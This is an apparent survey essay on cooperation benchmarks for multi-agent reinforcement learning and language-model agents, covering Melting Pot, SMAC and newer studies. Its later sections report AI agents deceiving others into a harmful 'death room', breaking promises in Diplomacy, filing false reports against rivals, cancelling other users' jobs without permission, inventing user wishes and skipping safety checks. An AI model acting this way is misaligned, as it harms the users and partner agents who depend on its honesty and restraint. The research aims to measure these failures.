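| **Defect** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1).

A penalty like this has no use in a shared-reward game, where no agent can gain at a teammate's expense. An Overcooked cook that punishes its partner, for example by blocking its way, loses the same reward as the partner. Agents in these games can make mistakes or follow clashing conventions, but they have no incentive to break a rule that the others keep.

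### Temptation and punishment in Melting Pot

In *Clean Up*, a player who cleans the river gives up apples while everyone shares the benefit, so each player is tempted to free ride by leaving the cleaning to others. Suppose a fair share of the cleaning takes 200 of the 1,000 steps. A free rider gains 200 steps of eating and loses 50 each time someone zaps it, so four zaps cancel the gain. Zapping also takes time that players could spend eating, so each would rather leave the punishing to someone else. But zapping removes a competitor for the apples, so a player might do it for purely selfish reasons.

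Punishment can also come too early. In one scenario, the background players eat for 200 steps, then clean for 200, and repeat. Agapiou and colleagues warn that focal players might fear that the background players will never clean, and so score badly by focusing too much on punishing them.

*Allelopathic Harvest* combines a convention with a norm. The sixteen players need to settle on one colour of berry, and enough of them have to plant it. The ripening formula from the section on Melting Pot shows how weak the incentive to plant is. At the start there are 116 plants of each colour. If players eat every berry as soon as it ripens, changing one plant from green to red raises the group's harvest by

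(117² + 115² − 2 × 116²) × 0.000005 = 0.00001 berries per step,

or 0.02 berries over the whole 2,000-step episode. Planting pays better once one colour dominates. With 300 red plants and 24 of each other colour, one more red plant adds about 2.8 berries over 1,000 steps. But that is only 0.17 berries per player, so a selfish player would still rather eat.

The game makes free riders easier to spot, because players take on the colour they last planted and may turn white after eating. The first zap freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a mark. If the player is zapped again within 50 steps, it is removed for another 25 and loses 10 points, as many as it gets from eating five of its favourite berries. In one scenario, fourteen focal players meet two strangers who may plant the wrong colour, and Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal players should punish them if they do.

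Being able to punish isn't enough to produce a norm. Selfish agents in *Clean Up* could zap each other throughout training but still didn't learn to keep the river clean.

### Learning to obey a taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to follow and enforce an existing rule. They built a separate world in which eight players collect berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after a player eats it, further berries are worth only 1 point for that player, and the delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the drop.

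There were three versions. The first had no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and the game marked anyone who ate it in a colour that only the other players could see. The third added a taboo on a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule". Players could punish one another with a beam:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked player | −20 | −35 | −55 |
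| Marked player | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Eating one taboo berry earns at most 4 points, so it stops paying once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%.

Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with a taboo first stopped zapping unmarked players, then got better at punishing marked ones, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Groups with either set of rules eventually collected more reward than groups without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

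The silly rule helped further, but only for part of training. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with each set of rules and divided training into ten periods. Populations with the silly rule earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The extra taboo led to more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Agents can use that skill to enforce any rule, but they have to learn to avoid each berry separately.

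Köster and colleagues also tested agents one at a time, with learning turned off, in a room that was empty except for one object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked player and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the important rule, those that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). In populations that also had the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39) and not significant.

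The idea of silly rules comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). In its simulations, silly rules help newcomers work out whether a group enforces its rules. Köster and colleagues instead explain silly rules as practice, and both explanations could be true.

### Learning a norm from other agents' punishments

The taboo in Köster and colleagues' experiment was built into the game, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the rule develop from the agents' own behaviour. They used *Allelopathic Harvest* and a version of *Clean Up* with two kinds of pollution, in which the agents have to concentrate on cleaning the same kind.

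Every agent could learn from all the punishments in the game, including those it hadn't seen itself. From these, each agent trained a classifier to estimate the probability Ψ that the group would punish what it was looking at. Training then added a reward for punishing in line with the group:

- +α for zapping a player when Ψ ≥ 0.5
- −β for zapping a player when Ψ < 0.5

In *Allelopathic Harvest*, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, which are small compared with the 2 points for a favourite berry. Both were five times larger in the *Clean Up* variant.

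This turns chance patterns in zapping into rules. If agents happen to zap players who plant blue slightly more often, the classifiers learn the pattern, the extra reward strengthens it, and planting blue becomes disadvantageous. Over 20 training runs of *Allelopathic Harvest*, the most common colour came to make up more than half the plants on average, and the group's return rose. Returns also rose in ten runs of the *Clean Up* variant. Agents didn't zap less than before, so Vinitsky and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from how the agents used their zaps.

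Some groups settled on blue berries, although every player preferred either red or green. This is realistic, since human groups also get stuck with norms that few members like.

When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, returns rose early and then fell, so Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers partway through. Returns may have fallen because, once agents stop breaking a rule, the classifier gets no more examples of violations and forgets the rule. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with public information. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn only rules whose violations leave a visible trace, such as a player's colour.

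### Are these norms in the ordinary sense?

A third experiment makes the rule public. In *Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), an "altar" in the middle of a modified *Allelopathic Harvest* shows which colour everyone should plant. Agents earned the most with the altar, less when the same rule existed but stayed hidden, and least when they could punish freely without any rule. With the hidden rule they gradually stopped punishing, while with the altar they punished more and more violators. The three experiments differ in what the researchers supplied:

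| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues | *Altared Environments* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rule** | The designers | The agents, through early punishments | The designers |
| **Why agents punish** | 15 points for each marked player | A reward for matching the group | 10 points for each violator |
| **Whom a violation harms** | The violator | The group | The group |
| **Can agents change the rule?** | No | Mainly before the classifiers freeze | No |

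In all three, agents learned how to punish, but the designers gave them the motive. Köster and colleagues say they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishment and did not show that punishment would evolve without it. Their taboo on poisonous berries also differs from most norms that restrain selfishness, because berries are plentiful and a player who eats a poisonous one harms only itself.

Agents in these worlds can't argue that a rule is unfair or propose a different one. Half the players in *Altared Environments* prefer green berries, but the altar shows red, and they can only comply or risk punishment.

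It is also unclear whether the agents' compliance depends on what others expect, as Bicchieri's account requires. Köster and colleagues' agents still avoided the harmless taboo berry when they were alone in the test room and no one could punish them. That looks more like a habit, though people also follow many norms when nobody is watching.

Psychologists disagree about how much a norm requires. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses Cecilia Heyes's division of normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary, such as telling someone "Your behavior is inappropriate." The agents comply and enforce, but they have no language for commentary. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement is also very simple. People are friendlier to those who behave in familiar ways. So punishment that agents learn through reward can count as enforcement,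 even if it is crude. The bigger difference from ordinary norms is that agents can't give reasons for a rule or challenge it.

These worlds can show an agent breaking a rule for its own benefit, and researchers can count how often it happens. Melting Pot's main score doesn't measure this, so they have to measure free riding and punishment separately.

### Norms among language-model agents

Language models can discuss a rule, which removes one of these limits. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents sharing a resource proposed a community norm and voted on it. DeepSeek-R1 agents quickly adjusted the effort their norms required, while GPT-4o agents left it almost unchanged. *Normative Modules* (2024) gave agents several chieftains who announced which fruit to harvest. An agent designed to work out which chieftain the others obeyed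 generally followed the right one more often than an ordinary agent.

AI agents also comment on one another's behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, during a flood of posts connected with an automated protocol. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 30 flooded communities that discussed these posts, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed them without being flooded. The complaints show disapproval, but not that anyone changed their behaviour.

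Language models don't necessarily punish the players who break a norm. In a game from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), each token that one of four players puts into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 but the group gains 0.6. When agents could pay to punish one another, contributions fell slightly, and those who contributed more received more punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step tended to become free riders in a similar game, even when punishments and rewards were available. Köster and colleagues' agents learned to punish violators because the game rewarded them for it, and these results suggest that giving agents the option to punish without such a reward may not be enough to sustain a norm.

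Agents can also abuse enforcement. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) told language models which norms to follow and let them report violators. Any report removed the accused agent and ended its rewards. Half the agents had been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the task. When agents competed to market products or run chatbot services, the fine-tuned agents filed false reports against their rivals, and the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as the fine-tuned ones.

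In a fishing world, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. Their best system tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. It removed half as many well-behaved agents as the simple system while removing the same share of bad ones. A *Clean Up* player can zap an innocent rival to get more apples, but it can't have the rival removed through a false accusation, as these agents did.

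Enforcement can also improve compliance without improving the result. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulated 100 farms run by a language model. The agents could refuse to trade with partners that hadn't committed to sending their output to humans. This option preserved what the paper calls alignment for longer than altruism alone, though alignment still declined. Adding a norm of enforcement raised alignment further (p = .059) but did not significantly increase the amount of beer that reached humans (p = .856).

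Most of these studies measure norms by what agents do. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) also examines what agents expect others to do and what they think others approve of, which is closer to Bicchieri's account. It then removes agents' ability to learn from one another or to choose partners by reputation, to see which of these a norm depends on. In the Melting Pot experiments, researchers could remove parts of an agent in the same way, but they had to infer its expectations from its movements and zaps.

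## Would these games have caught the failures of today's AI agents?

Most AI agents that now work in groups are language models, which take instructions in words and act through files, messages and software tools. Researchers have recorded such groups leaving safety checks undone, wasting resources that their users share, and deceiving one another when they benefit from it. Agents selling competing products might also keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Hanabi, Overcooked and SMAC could have shown very little of this. Melting Pot could have produced rough versions of most of these failures, but its main score would sometimes have counted them as successes.

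### Safety checks that no one makes

Diffusion of responsibility happens when each member of a group does less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of language models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

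No program can do both. The test has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 27 of the 28 and no one else would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases. The agents have to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the job either to one agent or to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team's manager split the work among eight coders, who had no contact with each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for the two weaker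 models.

This pattern partly reversed in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result in one task therefore did not reliably predict its result in the other.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 after they accounted for these three behaviours. That drop may overstate the behaviours' role, because the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for each label. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the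 models.

The best remedy was to give one coder authority to fix anything in the program and have the manager write a safety specification. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for safety.

Among the older games, Melting Pot's *Clean Up* comes closest to this failure, because no agent is assigned to clean the river. But free riders in *Clean Up* get more apples, while the coders gained nothing by ignoring a fault outside the part they had been given. Overcooked and SMAC match the coders' incentives better because teammates share a goal, but agents in those games work out their roles through training, and no manager tells them where their job ends.

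The usual tests would also have missed the failure because they compare teams with other teams. Finding it required comparing the team with a single agent doing the whole job. It also required scoring safety and cost separately, since a combined score can stay the same when a team improves one by worsening the other.

### A separate agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. In 77 scenarios, several users need the same limited resource. Either one agent serves them all, or each user has an agent of their own. These are the average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four environments:

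| What the users share | What counts | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for running AI jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

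In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The reasons varied. With the shared budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5%, counting only episodes run both ways). In 57% of Opus 5's failures when a patient's details arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had every fact it needed but still didn't book the patient in time.

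In the group bookings, the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet read it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 episodes, 73% succeeded with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the rule. In the clinic, better instructions raised the separate agents' score to 95.3%, above the single agent's. Much of the damage therefore came from how the systems handled messages and priorities, and developers can fix some of it without merging the agents into one.

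Melting Pot could have produced part of this. Players in *Commons Harvest* can use up a shared resource, and adding one program that controls them all would provide the missing comparison. But agents without language can't leave messages unread or invent claims about what a person wants, as Claude agents did in more than half of the group bookings. Melting Pot's players also have no users. An agent that drops its user's request may lose nothing itself, so its reward wouldn't necessarily reflect the harm to the user.

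A high group score can also hide harm to individual users. With the shared budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about 4 to 7 times per episode. Episodes in which this happened usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, perhaps because the lost jobs mattered less. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, by contrast, adding up everyone's returns would have exposed the agents that attacked strangers.

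### Lies in Diplomacy and other negotiations

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate, often in private, and then move at the same time. Players can break their promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero reached human level by combining a language model with a planning system. Its developers had trained it to be honest, but other researchers later showed it acting deceptively, according to *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026). *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to its strategy and less to its communication.

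Duffy and colleagues had language models play without special training. They used GPT-4o to pick out promises made by four of the models and check them against the next set of moves. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. Models broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral.

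Not all of these were lies. A failure to act counted as a broken promise, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Support orders were especially error-prone, so a player that promised support and then wrote the order wrongly would look like a traitor. The checking was also imperfect, because the judge's verdicts agreed only moderately across three settings (84% raw agreement, κ = 0.5).

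Smaller games make it easier to see who gains. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a promise that the model had supposedly made, showed them what the other players had promised, and let them choose privately whether to keep their own. Before testing any model, they listed every combination of promises in six games and worked out

Γ = (best reward from breaking the promise) − (reward from keeping it),

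assuming that everyone else keeps theirs. Breaking the promise pays only if Γ is above zero. The models broke 56.6% of promises, and most of the time their reasoning never mentioned that they were doing so. Having the promise assigned to them may be part of the reason.

In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents wrote a private plan before making a commitment. In the conditions with the most broken commitments, over 90% of the plans already described the break. But the rate of broken commitments is a poor measure of exploitation. In one game, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their commitments and averaged 2.99 points each, while GPT agents broke 96.7% and averaged 2.00. The Llama agents were cooperating despite what they had announced. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) also found that the kind of lie matters. Agents misstated their next move in 44% of declarations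 without permission to lie and 65% with it, but they promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2%.

In Casey and colleagues' own game, one agent has information that the others need. Four agents choose among four rooms, three of which contain food. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing one get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. The fourth room is a "death room", and any agent that enters it loses 1 point. Only one agent knows which room it is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told.

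If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out, two agents get 2 each and the two that share a room get 1 each, an average of 1.5. If one agent takes the death room, the other three can get 2 each. The informed agent gains 0.5 on average by letting someone else walk into it, while the victim loses 2.5 and the group loses 1 in total.

No one told the agents to deceive, but the informed agent did in 73% of 392 runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues count keeping quiet as deception, and Grok deceived this way in 69% of its runs. Under a stricter definition that requires causing a false belief, Grok's rate would drop sharply. Opus 5's would stay high, because it proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. When all four agents knew that one of them had the secret, deception collapsed in six of the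 eight models.

Agents can't gain from lies like these in the three shared-reward games, and Melting Pot's players can't make promises. Melting Pot could still include a silent version of the death-room game, in which the informed agent walks towards the bad room to draw others in, then turns away at the last moment. If that agent were the focal player, Melting Pot's main score would rise from 1.5 to 2 each time the trick worked. *Hidden Agenda*, its social deduction game, rewards concealment, but it assigns one player the role of impostor, so it can't show whether an agent would deceive without being given that role.

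### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without discussing it. Each one learns that if it cuts its price, the others will follow and everyone will earn less. Suppose two agents sell the same product, which costs them $1. Eight buyers value it at $5 each and buy from the cheaper seller. Each seller can charge $4 or $3, and they split the buyers if their prices are equal.

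| | Profit of each seller | Gain to all buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge $4** | 4 × 3 = 12 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 32 |
| **Both charge $3** | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 32 |

A seller that undercuts the other makes 8 × 2 = 16 and leaves its rival with nothing. For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging $4 is the cooperative choice.

Melting Pot's repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore produce the behaviour behind tacit collusion, where each player cooperates because the other would retaliate. But this would count as a success in the score. Counting every player's return would make it look even better, since the sellers together earn 24 instead of 16 and the buyers who pay for it aren't in the game. Adding the buyers wouldn't reveal the harm if researchers looked only at the total, which is 32 either way. They would have to report buyers and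 sellers separately and compare the price with what competing sellers would charge. The three shared-reward games have no rival sellers whose profits could be compared.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives some evidence that both sides' returns from a sale need to be counted. It trained language models to bargain over a price when neither side had all the information. Training for profit made them better at bargaining but less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, the result favoured the seller and left the two worse off in total than before training. The seller's return alone would have made the training look successful. This isn't collusion, since there was only one seller.

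### The Concordia Contest

The successor to the Melting Pot contest took place in 2024 and replaced grid worlds with situations described in words. A language model acts as game master, describing what the agents observe and determining the results of their actions. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed on the code around it, which controlled what the model remembered and what questions it answered before acting.

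| Situation | Where interests conflict |
|---|---|
| *Reality Show* | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| *Pub Coordination* | Friends want to meet but prefer different pubs, some of which may be closed |
| *Haggling* | Merchants both gain from a deal but disagree about the price |
| *Labor Collective Action* | A strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but each loses pay by striking |
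| *State Formation* | Two villages need an alliance against raiders, and their elders have to satisfy their own people |

The organisers defined cooperative success as mutual gain, but they didn't measure each party's gain directly. They designed most scenarios so that an agent does well only by finding deals that also help others, then ranked each entry by its agent's own return. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority.

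The average score across the held-out scenarios was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents averaged below 0.5 in most scenarios, above 0.5 in several, and close to 0.9 in one. They struggled most where success depended on persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline agent that the organisers supplied.

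The contest fixed some of Melting Pot's scoring problems. Its scale runs between the lowest and highest theoretically possible scores, so a bad baseline can no longer make the other agents look good. It ranked teams by Elo, the chess rating system, which prevents a few enormous scores from deciding the result. It also changed the place, time and number of players, which made it harder to write a fixed routine for each situation, though several teams reported much better scores during development than in the final test.

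The ranking still depended heavily on who played whom. The entry that led the main phase came last in the final, where the top six played each other, and the entry that won the final had been fourth in the main phase.

The most serious problem remains, because other players' losses still don't count against an agent. The organisers rely on their scenarios to make cooperation the best strategy, but they also included opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour and some partners who offered no chance to cooperate. Teams again tried to identify which players were on their side. One entry, Sherlock, looked for allies and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any, and another tried to detect its own clones. They finished 23rd and 20th of 26 on Elo, respectively, so the tactic didn't work this time. It may have failed because the scenarios were better, or because a small language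 model wasn't very good at recognising allies.

Concordia allows broken promises, which Melting Pot couldn't. In *Reality Show*, a contestant can agree to cooperate and then defect. But the main ranking doesn't distinguish returns earned this way from returns earned honestly, so researchers have to read the conversations to tell them apart.

### Two newer benchmarks

Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, test how much a team's success depends on the way its agents communicate. In one task, five agents have to find a 20-minute meeting slot, but each sees only its own calendar and may not reveal all of it. The agents first negotiate freely. Then they get a structured memory of the slots they have discussed, and finally a set procedure for proposing slots and voting. This is how often they found a time that suited everyone:

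| Model | Free conversation | With memory | With memory and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

These are small or older models, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores. In the other tasks, two agents each hold part of the evidence for a question, and a larger team collects resources on a map. Chu and colleagues also count the text that agents send each other and report the score per 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Hanabi also limits hints, but its rules fix what a hint can contain. MASBench lets researchers change the rules of conversation and measure both how much the conversation helps and how much text it uses. But all its tasks have a shared goal, so, like the three older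 shared-reward games, it cannot test for deception or exploitation.

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, change the incentives instead. Their 20 environments have two to six agents, and an agent's action is a single number that says how much it cooperates. The same game can run with three kinds of reward. Agents can receive their own payoff πᵢ, the average payoff of the group, or a mixture:

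Uᵢ = πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ πⱼ, summed over every other agent j,

where Dᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's payoff.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows the effect. Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 + 3D by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4D by cooperating and 1 + D by defecting. In both cases, cooperating is better once D is above 1/3. Changing D lets researchers find out whether a learning method cooperates because it is good at cooperating or because the reward leaves no temptation to defect. None of the four older games has D as a standard setting, although the Melting Pot paper did compare selfish agents with agents that shared their rewards.

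Pant and Yu also supply reference strategies from game theory, so researchers can compare what agents learn with a calculated solution. Their environments are much simpler than Melting Pot's, and the agents can't talk, so they can't make or break promises.

### What the older games still do better

A game of Hanabi ends with a score that needs no interpretation, but many of the findings about language models depend on another model's judgement. Casey and colleagues checked these judgements most thoroughly. All three of their judges agreed on 346 of 392 runs, and in a sample of 24, people agreed with the judges' exact category about 85% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues took their main outcomes from logs, but didn't compare their labels for unauthorised interference and invented claims with human judgements.

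The older kind of experiment is also cheap to repeat. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning methods in 20 environments with three kinds of reward and seven random seeds. All 6,720 training runs cost $10,500 in computing. By contrast, one pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, with separate Opus 5 agents that can talk, uses about 3.4 billion tokens. Paliskara and colleagues write that most researchers can't yet afford such experiments. High costs make it harder to test small changes or to tell a real effect from chance.

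Finally, agents in the older games usually start with no knowledge of the world. A language model has probably read about the Prisoner's Dilemma, Diplomacy and many famous betrayals, so its choice may reflect the game's payoffs or something it remembers. If an agent that began with random moves learns to freeze only crewmates who are alone, it learned that from the game, and researchers can change one rule and train it again to find out why. But such an agent has never followed an instruction, so it could not have shown what went wrong in the sepsis task, where the coders did only the part they had been given.

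## Did the popularity of these games bias research?

SMAC's popularity distorted comparisons between learning methods, and people kept repeating claims about the game after the evidence no longer supported those claims. It is much less certain that popular games drew researchers away from studying deception, exploitation and broken promises. Many researchers preferred to study teams with a common goal long before any of the four games existed, and others kept studying conflicts of interest throughout.

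A benchmark can bias research by affecting which methods win, which claims people believe or which problems they study. If it affects which methods win, the ranking should change on other maps or games. If it leads people to believe mistaken claims, they should keep making those claims after others have published evidence against them. Its effect on which problems people study is the hardest to establish, because nobody knows what researchers would have studied without the game.

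### How much research relied on one game

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed how 75 papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022 tested their methods. Many used a single environment, such as SMAC or MPE (a set of simple worlds with moving particles). A third of the papers gave no estimate of uncertainty, so readers couldn't tell whether a new method was better or just had lucky random seeds. By 2021, the best methods won nearly every battle on most of the 14 most popular SMAC maps, which left little room for a better method to stand out.

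Papers also reported widely different results for QMIX, the most popular method in the collection, on the same map, *MMM2*. Different versions of the game and different lengths of training explained some of this variation, but results still differed among papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported. A new method could therefore appear to beat QMIX because its authors had run QMIX badly.

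*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers published between April and December 2022. SMAC was still the most common environment by a wide margin, with MPE second, and QMIX's results still varied from paper to paper. One improvement was that researchers used fewer of the easy maps. Popularity alone doesn't make an environment a poor test, since the particle worlds that passed every check in the audit by Tessera and colleagues came from MPE.

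Evidence for the years since then is less systematic. Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2024) wrote in *POGEMA* that SMAC was the most common environment in papers at top conferences, but they gave no figures. In October 2026, *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) still tested a method on five of the original SMAC maps, along with three SMACv2 settings and an MPE task. Agents that saw only the clock did well on two of those five maps, *2s3z* and *2c_vs_64zg*. But the paper's agents learn from recorded games rather than by playing, which can make even an easy map difficult.

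Some researchers still describe SMAC much as its designers did in 2019. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) calls it challenging, realistic and well suited to assessing robustness, more than three years after Ellis and colleagues published their results with clock-only agents. Others have accepted the criticism. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that methods can overfit to fixed maps and recommends reporting more than the team's return.

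Old map names can cause confusion even when researchers switch to the newer version. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) uses SMACv2 but keeps the original names. Its *8m* scores come from battles with random starting positions, so readers can't compare them with *8m* scores from 2019.

### How six maps erased QMIX's lead

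By 2022, SMAC had 23 maps and no agreed set that every paper had to use. To find out how much the choice of maps could matter, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, using raw data that Samvelyan and colleagues had published. Those experiments compared QMIX with three other methods, including VDN, on 14 maps, with five training runs for each. VDN is simpler than QMIX because it adds up the agents' values, whereas QMIX learns how to combine them.

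Across all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than VDN and learned faster. Gorsane and colleagues then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a number and mix typical of published papers. On those six maps, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN learned faster.

There are 3,003 ways to choose 6 maps from 14, and 100,947 ways to choose 6 from 23. Gorsane and colleagues chose their six to demonstrate the danger, and they don't accuse any particular author of doing the same. A team that runs short of computing time, or leaves out the maps where training failed, may end up with a favourable selection without intending to.

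### Do the winners also win elsewhere?

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) compared nine methods on 25 shared-reward tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. Some of the tasks take place in a simulated warehouse, where robots have to fetch shelves and get a reward only when they complete a delivery. These are the best average returns of three of the methods:

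| Task | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, *3s5z* | 20.39 | 19.57 | 19.66 |
| SMAC, *MMM2* | 17.78 | 18.49 | 18.40 |
| Tiny warehouse, four robots | 49.42 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Small warehouse, four robots | 27.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The three methods did about equally well on SMAC, but VDN and QMIX learned almost nothing in the warehouse, a difference that testing only on SMAC would have missed. Both have to work out each agent's contribution from the team's rewards, which are rare in the warehouse, whereas a SMAC team earns some reward whenever it does damage.

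The comparison isn't perfectly even, because MAPPO trained for ten times as many steps. Papoudakis and colleagues consider this fair, since VDN and QMIX can reuse old experience and MAPPO can't. But MAPPO also trained for ten times as many steps on SMAC, so the extra training can't explain why the gap is so much larger in the warehouse.

More recent methods have a similar problem. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) report that many methods that had led on SMAC and a football game did worse than standard methods on other shared-reward tasks. They list SMAC as the only previous test for three of the 11 methods they selected. This is the best evidence of bias in the debate. A researcher who chose a method for its SMAC score could easily have chosen the wrong one for a warehouse.

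### How a shared reward favours certain methods

When teammates share a reward, it is natural to use that single number as their score, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The same problem can produce "lazy agents" in Melting Pot. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), which introduced VDN, gives the example of a two-player football team rewarded for each goal. If one player is worse at scoring, the team does worse on average when that player shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

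VDN and QMIX address this by splitting the team's value into a part for each agent. Agents with separate goals have no team value to split, so this requires a shared reward, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out.

Researchers can still create one by adding the agents' rewards together, but this changes the game. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section receive the sum of their rewards, the table becomes:

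| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 4 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2 |

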